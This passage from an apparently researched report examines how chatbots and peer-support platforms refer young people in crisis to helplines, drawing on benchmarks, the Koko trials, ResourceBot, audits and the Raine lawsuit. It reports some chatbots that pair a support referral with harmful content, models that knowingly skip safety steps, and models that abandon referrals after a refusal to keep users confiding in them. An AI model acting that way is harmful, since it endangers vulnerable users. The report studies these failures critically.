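Brewster's test could not measure excessive caution, because all 75 conversations involved an emergency. A chatbot that gave a helpline number in reply to every message, even a harmless one, would have scored 100% on referrals. A fair test also needs harmless conversations. It needs intermediate cases too, because in research cited by Zuromski and colleagues, a chatbot sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk cases and missed more obvious danger.

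### Current models and tests written for teenagers

No one appears to have repeated Brewster's test on current chatbots, and newer research barely covers companion chatbots. General assistants have improved, at least in handling explicit risk. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions.

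Transluce found that chatbots increasingly combined help and harm in the same reply, for example by advising the user to seek support and then providing the harmful material they had requested. A test that only checks for a helpline number would count such a reply as a success. In response, OpenAI said the report showed "encouraging progress", and Anthropic and Google pointed to their existing work on crisis support.

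*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test for teenagers. The researchers worked with 12 clinicians to write 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. They created 983 versions in which the teenager disclosed more or less, accepted or declined help, or pushed back when the chatbot set a limit. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 models, and another language model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria.

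The overall failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the researchers added instructions that gave the user's age range and told the model to put teen safety first. With these instructions, the rates for individual models ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

These rates are high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a model as failing a criterion for a whole scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions. When they compared matched conversations in which the teenager accepted or declined help, the failure rates were 20% to 24% without the instructions and about 13% with them.

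The instructions to be careful with teenagers worked much better for some problems than for others, and they don't help much if a model can't detect that a teenager is in danger. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but models still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these arose.

Mock and colleagues also examined the saved reasoning that nine models produced before replying. When the reasoning didn't identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't include all the necessary steps, 58% failed, and when it included every step, 14% failed. The cases with complete plans may have been easier, so planning probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

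In 6% of cases, the model identified the risk in its reasoning but deliberately skipped or postponed a necessary step, usually because the teenager had already refused help. A counselor would ask about that refusal, which is the idea behind barrier reduction.

Other new benchmarks support some of these findings. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports an average score of 28% for handling mental health. Telling the models that they were talking to a child of a specific age raised overall scores by 26 points, but scores for psychological and emotional safety by only 14. This complements the result from Mock and colleagues, whose instructions included much more than the user's age. Companies may already have the user's age and not use it. In Common Sense Media's 2025 test, only ChatGPT adapted its answers to the user's age, while the other three chatbots claimed not to know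 it even if the tester had entered it at registration.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models with a benchmark for Chinese teenagers. The model that did best on single messages did not do best in longer conversations, so a parent or school that looked at only one score could choose the wrong product.

### What a simulated teenager cannot show

In all of these tests, adults or software posed as young people. Zuromski and colleagues found no study of real conversations between adolescents and general assistants or companions, and adults have mostly decided what counts as a good reply. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager in SAFE-Teen as mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked its messages.

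The resulting errors could go in either direction. Researchers often choose difficult cases, which makes failures look more common than they are in everyday use. Julian De Freitas, who studies how people interact with AI at Harvard Business School, told Science News that we still need to know whether the average teenager is at risk or whether these are "extreme exceptions". But messages based on training cases may be clearer than what a frightened 14-year-old would write, which would make the chatbots look better than they are.

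Mock and colleagues used developer interfaces, so their results leave out any crisis banner or parental alert in the companies' apps. Testing the apps includes those features, but the result may depend on the account, the country and the day. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, which covered questions about eating and weight, warns that repeating its test could produce different answers. Brewster and colleagues had only one conversation for each combination of chatbot and emergency, so one unlucky reply could affect a chatbot's result.

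Automated grading allows thousands of repeats, but it is less reliable on the subtle cases that matter most. In the 30 conversations that clinicians checked for SAFE-Teen, the grading model matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgments, but most of those judgments were only about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on how well the chatbot had responded was more moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

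Simulated users also can't show whether a teenager would call the number, so finding that out requires a study of real people. Companies could make the simulations more realistic by sharing data. OpenAI and Anthropic have started searching their users' chats for patterns and giving Transluce anonymized summaries, but not the conversations themselves.

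## A randomized trial of helpline referral on the Koko platform

The best evidence on whether people use a helpline after a referral comes from Koko, a peer-support platform where users post about a stressful situation and get replies suggesting a less painful way to look at it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) compared two kinds of helpline referral, a plain list and a fuller version, among Koko users who seemed to be in crisis. Among those who answered a follow-up question, 48.9% of people given the fuller version said they had used a service, compared with 39.8% of people given the list.

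### From 39,450 sign-ups to 652 answers

The trial covered everyone who joined Koko between August 10 and September 20, 2017. Koko's server randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the app when it created their account. Most participants never reached the part that differed between versions, because about a quarter never posted anything and Koko's crisis detection flagged only 5.4% of those who did post.

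| Stage | Fuller referral | Plain list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Koko | 19,612 | 19,838 | 39,450 |
| Posted and were flagged as in crisis | 775 | 805 | 1,580 |
| Answered the follow-up | 325 | 327 | 652 |
| Reported using a service | 159 | 130 | 289 |

Koko did not record ages. In a separate survey of 496 users in 2017, the average age was 18.2, with a standard deviation of 5.8 years. The trial therefore probably included many teenagers and many adults, but it can't show whether the referral worked as well for a 14-year-old as for older users.

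As soon as a user wrote a post, Koko's classifiers assessed whether anyone might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm. Koko accepted classifications made with more than 95% confidence. Three trained moderators reviewed the other posts, which took 77 seconds on average. A chatbot without moderators would have to rely on software for the uncertain cases too.

On a test set of more than 10,000 posts, the classifiers had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%, and 90% of their flags were correct. Crises were much rarer in the trial, so probably closer to 65% to 75% of the trial's flags were correct.

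The users' own answers fit that estimate. Of the 1,580 people flagged, 65.5% agreed that they were in crisis, 17.8% said Koko had misread them and 16.7% said they had been writing about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues kept them all in the analysis, partly because someone who fears the police has a reason to deny being in crisis.

### What the two groups saw

Koko's chatbot, KokoBot, asked every flagged user what was troubling them most. Of those who agreed they were in crisis, just over half chose suicidal thoughts and about a fifth chose self-injury. KokoBot then listed services for the user's country and problem. Americans with an eating disorder, for example, saw the National Eating Disorders Association, which has since closed its helpline.

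The control group then went back to the app. In the treatment group, KokoBot asked another question, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" People who answered "very likely" also went back to the app, because the researchers thought it unethical to add more steps for someone already willing to contact a helpline.

People who answered "not likely" received barrier reduction, in which KokoBot showed a menu of five reasons for avoiding crisis services. Choosing a reason opened a short message that acknowledged the concern and then corrected the misunderstanding behind it. For example, someone who feared that a call would bring the police to their home could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

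The reasons on the menu came from Koko's users, thousands of whom the company had asked why they ignored the services it suggested. Trained raters sorted a random sample of 245 answers. In about 13% of them, users said they were not really in danger and could handle things themselves. The researchers left this reason off the menu because KokoBot had no way to determine whether the person was wrong, and contradicting someone who was right might put them off altogether.

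### Reasons for not using a helpline

Only 21.8% of the treatment group said they were very likely to use a service. Among the rest, who could choose several reasons, 53.1% just wanted to chat, 42.5% did not want the police called, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals and 13.7% had no phone.

Some crisis services work by chat, which may suit people who just want to chat and are hard to persuade otherwise. In the treatment group, 18.5% of people reported using a crisis text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline. People in the control group also used text lines more than hotlines, at 14.4% and 4.6%. A referral for young people should probably list the texting option first.

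Barrier reduction is better suited to fear of the police, because a fact can address it. Koko's users are not the only people with this fear. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* describes a survey in which only 22.2% of people had heard of 988. After reading basic information about it, 71.5% said they would be willing to use it, but 87.1% had at least one concern, commonly about police involvement, forced hospitalization or fees. People with suicidal thoughts were much less willing to use it than others.

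MDedge summarizes a survey of 118 people in Oregon aged 18 to 24 who had suicidal thoughts. Those who had never texted a crisis line doubted that it would work or felt embarrassed, and Koko's menu listed neither reason.

### A gain of nine points or four

Among people who answered the follow-up, the fuller referral raised reported use from 39.8% to 48.9%, a relative increase of 23%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is 3% to 46%, so the true effect could be very small or quite large.

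But 58.7% of the people flagged never answered. If none of them used a service, the rates fall to 16.1% for the plain list and 20.5% for the fuller referral. The paper reports a ratio of 1.20 for this comparison, but these percentages give 1.27. Koko would have to give the fuller referral to about 11 people for one more to use a service if only those who answered are counted, and to about 23 if everyone who didn't answer is counted as not using one.

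People's stated intentions were a poor guide to whether they later reported using a service. Of those who had answered "very likely", 69.0% reported using one, but so did 43.3% of those who had answered "not likely". Because the "not likely" group was much larger, it accounted for about 110 of the 159 people in the treatment group who reported using a service. A chatbot that stops encouraging people to seek help after the first "no" would therefore miss many who might still make contact.

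The trial can't directly show how much barrier reduction increased service use among reluctant people, because KokoBot never asked the control group how likely they were to use a service. A rough estimate is possible if the control group had the same share of willing people as the treatment group and 69.0% of them also used a service. Willing people would then make up about 49 of the control group's 130 service users, leaving 81 service users among roughly 256 reluctant people, or 32%. On these assumptions, barrier reduction raised use among reluctant people from about 32% to 43%.

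That estimate assumes the question itself had no effect, but being asked to "be honest" about calling a helpline could prompt someone to think about it seriously. The researchers found no link between the number or kind of reasons a person explored and whether they later used a service, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. It is also unclear how many people opened the explanations. The paper reports that 78.2% of reluctant users did, but 78.2% is also the share of the treatment group who were reluctant, so the paper may have confused the two figures.

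### What this means for 100 people in crisis

Suppose 100 people in crisis post on Koko. With a sensitivity of 64%, the system flags about 64 of them, and the other 36 get no referral. At the lower pair of rates, about 13 of the 64 would report using services if they all got the fuller referral, compared with about 10 if they all got the plain list.

This calculation assumes that the classifiers do as well on real users as they did on the test posts. It also assumes that people truly in crisis respond to a referral the same way as people flagged by mistake, and that nobody who ignored the follow-up used a service. The last assumption lowers the figures, which would be about 31 and 25 if people who ignored the follow-up behaved like those who answered.

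With the plain list, Koko would have needed to raise its detection sensitivity from 64% to about 81% to get as many people to a service (13) as the better referral. Adding a question and five short messages is much easier than that and creates no extra false alarms, but it doesn't help the 36 people the system missed.

### Self-reports and missing answers

KokoBot sent the follow-up five hours after the referral, and the median user started it about 11 hours after seeing the list of resources. It asked, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" Trying a resource could mean an hour with a counselor or a quick look at a website. For about two in five people who said yes, the paper lists the service they tried as unknown.

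Another result suggests that people interpreted the question loosely. Among those who had told KokoBot they were not in crisis, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues conclude that some of the denials may have been untrue. That is plausible, but some of the later answers may have been untrue instead.

Overreporting would not by itself create a difference between the groups if it were equally common in both. But the treatment group had more reason to overreport, because these users had just discussed helplines with KokoBot and some may not have wanted to admit that they then did nothing. Jaroszewski and colleagues recommend that future studies track helpline use objectively, and records from the helplines themselves would be better still.

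The missing answers are a bigger problem. The response rates were reassuringly close, at 42% in the treatment group and 41% in the control group, and filling in the missing answers with statistical estimates gave nearly the same result. But those estimates rely on the very little Koko knew about people at the start. If non-responders in the control group used services about seven percentage points more often than those in the treatment group, the benefit would disappear. There's no obvious reason to expect that, but nobody can rule it out. Non-responders were also slightly more likely to be at high risk (50.6%, compared with 45.8% of responders), so the trial provides the least evidence about the people who most needed help.

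Robert Morris, the paper's second author, co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company selling safety services to social networks. The paper discloses this. Automatic randomization made it hard to favor one group, but an independent team should repeat the trial.

### A second trial, with a safety plan

In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted that many social media platforms automatically show a hotline to users who search for or post about suicide, but that little research had examined whether young people use it. They tested an alternative in another trial on Koko, with 374 users aged 18 to 25.

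By this time Koko reached people through other platforms. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) describes how this worked on Tumblr. When a user searched for any of more than 1,300 terms, including slang and deliberate misspellings, Tumblr showed links to crisis services and Kokobot sent a direct message. If the user replied, Kokobot asked about a recent problem, and classifiers used the answer to direct them to other users, a crisis line or a short self-help course.

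The control group received a crisis hotline number. The other group spent about a minute answering questions about what had upset them, what helped them cope and whom they could talk to. Koko turned their answers into a safety plan, shown on the same page as the hotline, that they could save as a screenshot. This group reported a larger drop in hopelessness ten minutes later and was more than twice as likely to report using the resources provided.

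That looks much better than the 23% increase in the first trial, but the two groups had received different resources. Someone with a safety plan could use it by calling a friend or watching a funny video, without contacting a helpline. The trial therefore supports adding a safety plan to a helpline number but doesn't show how many more people reached a counselor. It was also a quarter of the size of the first, relied on self-reports and included nobody under 18.

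The trial's result on hopelessness is more convincing than the data from Koko's short courses because the trial had a control group. Dobias and colleagues found large drops in hopelessness after two of the courses, but they had no control group and measured only people who finished. Between about 25% and 57% of those who started a course completed it, and those who left may have been the ones who felt worse.

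The trial also caused an ethical dispute. Koko counted agreement to its privacy policy and terms of service as consent. Stony Brook University, whose researchers analyzed the data, classified the work as not involving human subjects. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called it unethical to try an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. Morris replied that asking for further consent then would have driven many people away from the resources. Everyone received the hotline number, so nobody lost the usual safeguard. But few users read terms of service, so most participants probably did not know they were in an experiment.

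### ResourceBot: 221 attempts and no reported calls

Barrier reduction did much worse in a different setting. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), including Jaroszewski and Nock, adapted it for a smartphone app in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. They recruited 74 US adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks.

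ResourceBot opened when a participant rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but no more than once a day. It checked that the person was distressed, offered services to call or text, asked what might stop them from using one and responded to the answer. It opened 221 times for 36 people, who completed it 87% of the time, a very high rate for a digital health tool. A follow-up an hour later asked whether they had used a crisis service. Participants did not report using one in any of the 165 responses.

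The small sample does not explain this result. If each of the 35 people who engaged with ResourceBot had a 20% chance of reporting that they used a service, as in Koko's treatment group, the chance that none of them would report it is less than one in a thousand.

The setting differed from Koko's in several ways. ResourceBot opened at quite low levels of intent, when many people may not have thought they needed a crisis line. The follow-up came after one hour, compared with eleven on Koko. Of the 35 people, 28 used the tool more than once, so they may have stopped paying attention to messages they had already read.

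I would put more weight on who the participants were.

 

The participants' average age was 35, and the third who had already called a crisis line rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. At the start of the study, 49 of the 74 participants said they would avoid crisis lines because they would not help. This was also the most common reason given in the follow-ups (46%), just ahead of having handled things alone (42%). Barrier reduction corrects misunderstandings, which are not the problem for someone who has called a helpline and found it useless. Teenagers are less likely to have called one before, so Koko's result may be a better guide to how they would respond.

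Coppersmith and colleagues had no control group, so they could not compare ResourceBot with a simple pop-up message. Still, nobody made a call after using the tool, so it did not raise uptake, at least within the hour.

### What general assistants do after "no thanks"

No one appears to have published a randomized trial of helpline referrals by a generative chatbot. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, an audit that ran 2,550 scripted conversations between simulated users and 17 models in September 2026. Each user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

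The models recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource. The scripted user then answered, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." This answer closely matches the most common reason on Koko, wanting to chat, so a chatbot could have asked what put the user off calling. Of the 8,818 later replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers.

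The models mostly repeated the referral or dropped it. Eight of the 17 stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at once, although it asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept recommending help through all ten refusals but asked about safety in only 2.0% of those replies. Models that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

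Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Koko's results suggest that giving up after one refusal is a mistake, since 43.3% of the people who had said "not likely" later reported using a service. But KokoBot responded to the reason for the refusal, so the results don't support repeating the same helpline number ten times. The scripted users in the audit had no stated age and refused in the same words every time, and the tests left out any safeguards in the companies' apps.

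Asking about barriers may matter most for the people at greatest risk. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six possible replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Their top choice was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources. But the preference for referrals and handoffs over continued conversation was weaker among people with suicidal thoughts in the past year, and almost disappeared among those with two or more signs of risk.

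A generative chatbot could ask an open question where KokoBot needed a menu, and respond to reasons the menu left out, such as embarrassment. It would need checked facts to do this safely. If it invented a reassuring figure about police visits and the user found out, they would have another reason not to trust the referral.

### The missing comparison

Everyone in both Koko trials received a helpline referral, as did everyone who completed ResourceBot's sequence. The first trial shows that a better referral probably works better than a plain one, but it does not show that a plain one works better than none. In the control group, 39.8% of those who answered the follow-up reported using a service, but some would have done so without the list, because they already knew a number or a friend gave them one. The trial did not measure how many. The list made little difference if 35% would have used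 a service anyway, but a large one if only 5% would have.

This gap affects nearly every chatbot that shows a crisis number. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* calls the pop-up with a crisis line the gold standard for a safe response, but finds little data suggesting that it works. Research cited by Nepal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it, since programs to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behavior.

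Coppersmith and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign people to an interactive tool or a pop-up reminder, or that vary what the same person sees on different occasions. These would be useful, but they would again compare one referral with another.

A company could estimate the effect of a plain referral without withholding it from anyone who would normally get it. If its classifier gives each message a risk score and the chatbot shows the helpline only above a threshold, the company could compare users just above and just below that threshold. The two groups are almost equally likely to be in danger, but only the higher-scoring group sees the referral. If that group contacted helplines noticeably more often, the referral would be the likely cause. The company would need many conversations near the threshold and a way to match them with helpline records without exposing anyone's identity.

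Koko may be able to help with this. In the interview *We have to reach young people where they are* (Kantor, 2025), Morris said Koko directs users at imminent risk to about 300 helplines around the world and was starting partnerships with language models and companion chatbots.

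## What people in crisis did with the referral, and whether helplines help

In a small study of US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis, nobody reported contacting a helpline afterwards. There is better evidence that helplines help the people who contact them, at least in how they feel when the call or chat ends.

### Why 53 adults chose a chatbot

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. They recruited the adults in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America, and asked them to describe the occasion they remembered best. About 40% of the adults were 18 to 25, and 68% had used ChatGPT.

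The researchers defined a crisis broadly, as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning. The most common trigger was trouble involving another person, such as a death or a family fight (40%), followed by a worsening mental health condition (28%) and feeling overwhelmed by life (25%). Only four people (8%) described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot.

Of the participants, 33% feared that others would judge them, 32% had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Some of those with nobody available had a regular therapist but needed help outside office hours. One person's only support was their boyfriend, who was the source of the problem.

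A helpline can be reached outside office hours, but a human still answers, and that person might judge the caller or feel burdened. Of the participants, 53% had never tried a helpline, and only three of the others said they would often or always be likely to use one.

### What they did afterwards

During the conversation, 44% mainly vented, 19% asked for advice and 11% wanted information, for example about a racing heart. Afterwards, 60% did something that Ajmani and colleagues classed as a positive, evidence-based action, including using a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), seeking professional care (20%) and talking to a friend or relative (18%). Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers took as a sign that the crisis had eased.

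Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One frustrated participant said the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling.

Zuromski and colleagues cite this study as evidence that giving a young person a phone number is not enough, and add that some of the adults in it found the referral distressing. Ajmani and colleagues also mention "some respondents" in their discussion, but their results describe only this one person. The study is therefore weaker evidence that referrals upset people than Zuromski and colleagues suggest.

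The zero is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many of the 53 people received a referral. Suppose each person who got one had a 20% chance of contacting a helpline, roughly the lower estimate for Koko's fuller referral. If chatbots had referred all 53, the chance of nobody making contact would be less than one in 100,000. If they had referred only ten, it would be about 11%, so zero would not be very surprising.

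The survey asked an open-ended question about what people did "immediately after" the conversation, so someone who called a helpline two days later might not have mentioned it. The researchers also recruited only people who had used a chatbot in a crisis, which excluded anyone who called 988 instead.

The encouraging 60% figure has similar problems. The study had no comparison group, and some people would have called a friend or therapist anyway. Most of the volunteers (79%) were satisfied with the chatbot, and people with worse experiences may have been less willing to spend 45 minutes describing them. No participants were under 18.

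### A bridge to another person

The 16 experts were six clinicians and ten advocates, four of whom worked with young people. They wanted a chatbot to prepare the user to talk to a person. One suggested asking whether the user had a place or a person they could go to the next day. Ajmani and colleagues recommend "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user choose someone to contact and work out what to say. They would keep the helpline referral as an option and accept that gradual preparation may be wrong for someone who needs help immediately.

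A long, supportive conversation also has risks. An expert who runs a support group for obsessive-compulsive disorder warned that seeking reassurance is a common compulsion and that a chatbot could reinforce it. It might be better to tell these users that it is all right not to know.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies use the standard hotline message mainly to avoid liability, and that a teenager opening up for the first time may feel dismissed by it and be less willing to seek help again. They want chatbots to ask directly about risk, stay supportive during the referral and offer to practice a crisis line call with the user. They say chatbots should still recommend emergency care when someone needs it, even if the user objects.

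This is a proposal, and the teenager is a hypothetical example. The proposal covers adults and older adolescents, and Kaveladze and colleagues say younger children need stricter safeguards. They also suggest legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines for crisis support, which would benefit Microsoft, the maker of the Copilot chatbot. Microsoft's research arm supported the work, and several of the authors have worked for the company.

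### The missing study of young people

The most important finding in the review by Zuromski and colleagues is that no research has examined whether people under 18 use the services that general assistants and companion chatbots recommend, or how they fare if they do. The first Koko trial comes close, but it used a scripted chatbot and did not record ages.

The companies could answer part of this question now with their click data, but a user who clicks may give up while waiting for a counselor. Zuromski and colleagues therefore propose follow-up surveys, and partnerships with crisis services to check whether referred users make contact.

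One proposal for finding out how young people fare is to follow high-risk adolescents, for example after a hospital stay, with short surveys several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they had contacted for support. Participants could also share their chatbot transcripts or use a chatbot run by the researchers. This could show whether young people who confide in a chatbot then put off telling a parent or clinician. It would be harder to show that the chatbot caused the delay, because teenagers may use it most when they are already getting worse.

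For now, the closest evidence comes from a service with human counselors. Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, studied krisenchat, a German crisis chat for people under 25. They surveyed 247 users, with an average age of 17, whom counselors had advised to seek further help. Four weeks later, 120 of them (48.6%) said they had contacted the recommended service or person. The other 127 gave these reasons, among others, for not doing so:

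| Reason for not seeking further help | Share of the 127 |
|---|---|
| Feared other people's reactions | 40.9% |
| Feared that their parents would find out | 33.1% |
| Feared being admitted to a psychiatric ward | 25.2% |
| Felt they did not deserve help because the problem was their own fault | 24.4% |
| Thought they could handle it alone | 21.3% |

The true follow-through rate was probably lower than 48.6%, because the sample included only 13.2% of the users who had received a recommendation. If none of the others acted on it, the rate would be about 6%. The users in the sample had also exchanged at least 20 messages with a trained person, so a chatbot that shows a banner might do worse. A chatbot company could easily copy the method of asking users a month later whether they had contacted the service and, if not, why.

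### Does contacting a helpline help?

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 studies of easily accessible help for adults with suicidal thoughts or behavior. Sixteen of them looked at telephone or text-based crisis support. People who talked to counselors consistently felt less distressed afterwards, and text-based counseling worked about as well as telephone counseling. In a study of the US lifeline's chat service, with 13,130 survey responses, two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end. The exception was a moderated Dutch online forum where suicidal people talked to each other; 35% of its users felt better and 12% felt worse.

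Most of these studies compared the same people before and after they contacted a helpline. This design is weak because people tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway. A US study is more convincing because it found that callers improved more when the counselor had taken a particular course in suicide intervention, a difference that time alone can't easily explain.

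Spahn and colleagues excluded studies of people under 18. Zuromski and colleagues cite evidence that text-based crisis services reduce young people's distress in the short term and that young texters find them helpful, but consider the evidence insufficient to show whether these services reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior.

*Suitability of Text-Based Communications for the Delivery of Psychological Therapeutic Services* describes a study of 902 children aged 8 to 18 who contacted a Dutch children's helpline. Their well-being improved after both chats and phone calls, but more after chats, which lasted about 30 minutes compared with 8 for calls. The benefit was still there a month later among the 223 children who answered a follow-up.

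Helplines may prevent suicide even though there is insufficient evidence to show that they do. Few treatments for suicidal young people have good evidence behind them. None of the treatments tested in the recent large randomized trials reviewed in *Suicide Prevention in Youth* reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts.

### Suicide deaths since the launch of 988

The most encouraging evidence on deaths is a study published in JAMA in April 2026. The researchers used earlier trends to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide between July 2022, when 988 replaced a longer number, and the end of 2024. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), they projected 39,901 deaths, but an estimated 35,529 people died, 11% fewer. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls had increased most, and 10.6% below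 it where they had increased least.

We would expect this pattern if 988 saved lives, but there are other possible explanations. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, the mental health policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer points out that states with high use of 988 may also have invested more in other kinds of suicide prevention. The fall in suicides was also almost as large in the states with the smallest increases in calls as it was nationally. Either a modest rise in calls had a large effect in those states, or something else was reducing deaths across the country.

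The researchers also repeated the analysis without the pandemic years and still found fewer deaths than expected. But KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicide deaths at all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025, although contacts with 988 continued to grow. That figure is provisional and includes older adults, so it doesn't contradict the JAMA study.

According to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026), fewer than one in five people in crisis contact the line. In a survey by Ueda-Ballmer, far more adults under 50 named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. Chatbots therefore reach many people whom helplines don't, which is the best argument for connecting the two.

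### Connecting the chat to a counselor

A warm handoff, where the user doesn't have to make the call, would probably be most useful to people like the one-third of Ajmani's participants who had nobody available, or the participant who chose ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort". It would be less useful to those who feared judgment or being a burden, because they had chosen a chatbot to avoid talking to a person.

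Barrier reduction raised reported service use on Koko and might ease such fears. But Spahn and colleagues describe a Dutch trial with 772 website visitors in which it did not increase clicks on a helpline link. Of the people who received it, 33.1% clicked the link, compared with 35.7% of the control group.

Handing a user over from a chatbot to a counselor raises a serious privacy problem. A counselor who can read the earlier conversation can help without making the user start again, but the user may have written things they never meant a person to see. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, a young adult felt safer texting a service that could not contact anyone they knew or send emergency services to their home. A chatbot account may contain a name, an email address and months of personal conversations. At a minimum, the chatbot should ask before connecting a user to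 a counselor and let the user decide what the counselor sees.

Helplines may also have too few counselors. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* reports that contacts with the line grew from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024. By March 2026, contacts were 15% higher than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Only 12 states had passed telephone fees to fund the service by October 2025.

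Chatbots could add a lot to this demand. Ajmani and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If one in ten of them were in the United States and accepted a handoff, 988 would receive 120,000 contacts a week on top of the about 125,000 it averaged in 2024. People who call on their own might then wait longer.

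A trial could offer a live connection to half of the users flagged as in crisis and the usual helpline button to the other half. Researchers would need to record how many people accepted, how long they waited, how many talked to a counselor, and how distressed they were before and after. Over the following months, they would track suicidal thoughts and attempts. They should also count unwanted police visits and check whether users stopped confiding in the chatbot.

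### Telling a trusted adult

A chatbot can also encourage a young person to tell an adult. Unlike an automatic alert, this leaves the decision with the young person, but the chatbot still has to suggest someone safe.

Krisenchat's counselors ask about living conditions and existing support before they recommend anyone. For minor problems, they usually suggest an adult the user already trusts. They first suggest a professional, such as a school psychologist, if the authorities may eventually need to be involved. In the follow-up survey, 20% of users said the main recommendation had been to talk to their parents, and 23% named a school psychologist or social worker. Baldofski and colleagues found no significant difference in how often users followed the recommendations.

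Building trust takes time, which matters most when the home is unsafe. According to Baldofski and colleagues, young people in danger often begin with a minor problem to test whether they can trust the service, and counselors may not recognize the danger until a later session. If a chatbot urged such a user to tell a parent during the first conversation, or alerted the parent itself, it could make things worse before the user had mentioned any violence.

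Researchers could test ways of encouraging young users to tell an adult by randomly assigning them to a chatbot that only advises it or to one that helps them choose the person and practice what to say. They would ask afterwards whether the user told anyone, how the adult reacted, and whether telling the adult led to care, punishment or violence.

A study of alerts to adults would also have to measure how often young people disclose a crisis when they know an alert is possible. Otherwise, it would miss those who kept quiet to avoid one.

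Both studies would have difficulty including the young people most at risk from their families. Baldofski and colleagues left out users whom krisenchat considered in danger at home, so their results provide little evidence about this group. Requiring a parent's permission to take part would exclude many of the same people.

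## ChatGPT and teenagers: helpline messages, a lawsuit and new alerts

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's death. Both sides accept that ChatGPT referred the boy to help, but they disagree about how useful those referrals were while the conversation continued. In September, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a way to alert parents if their teenager seemed to be in danger.

### The death of Adam Raine

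Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* called the suit the first of its kind against the company. Matthew Raine later told Congress that ChatGPT had turned from a homework helper into "a confidant and then a suicide coach" (Fortune, 2025).

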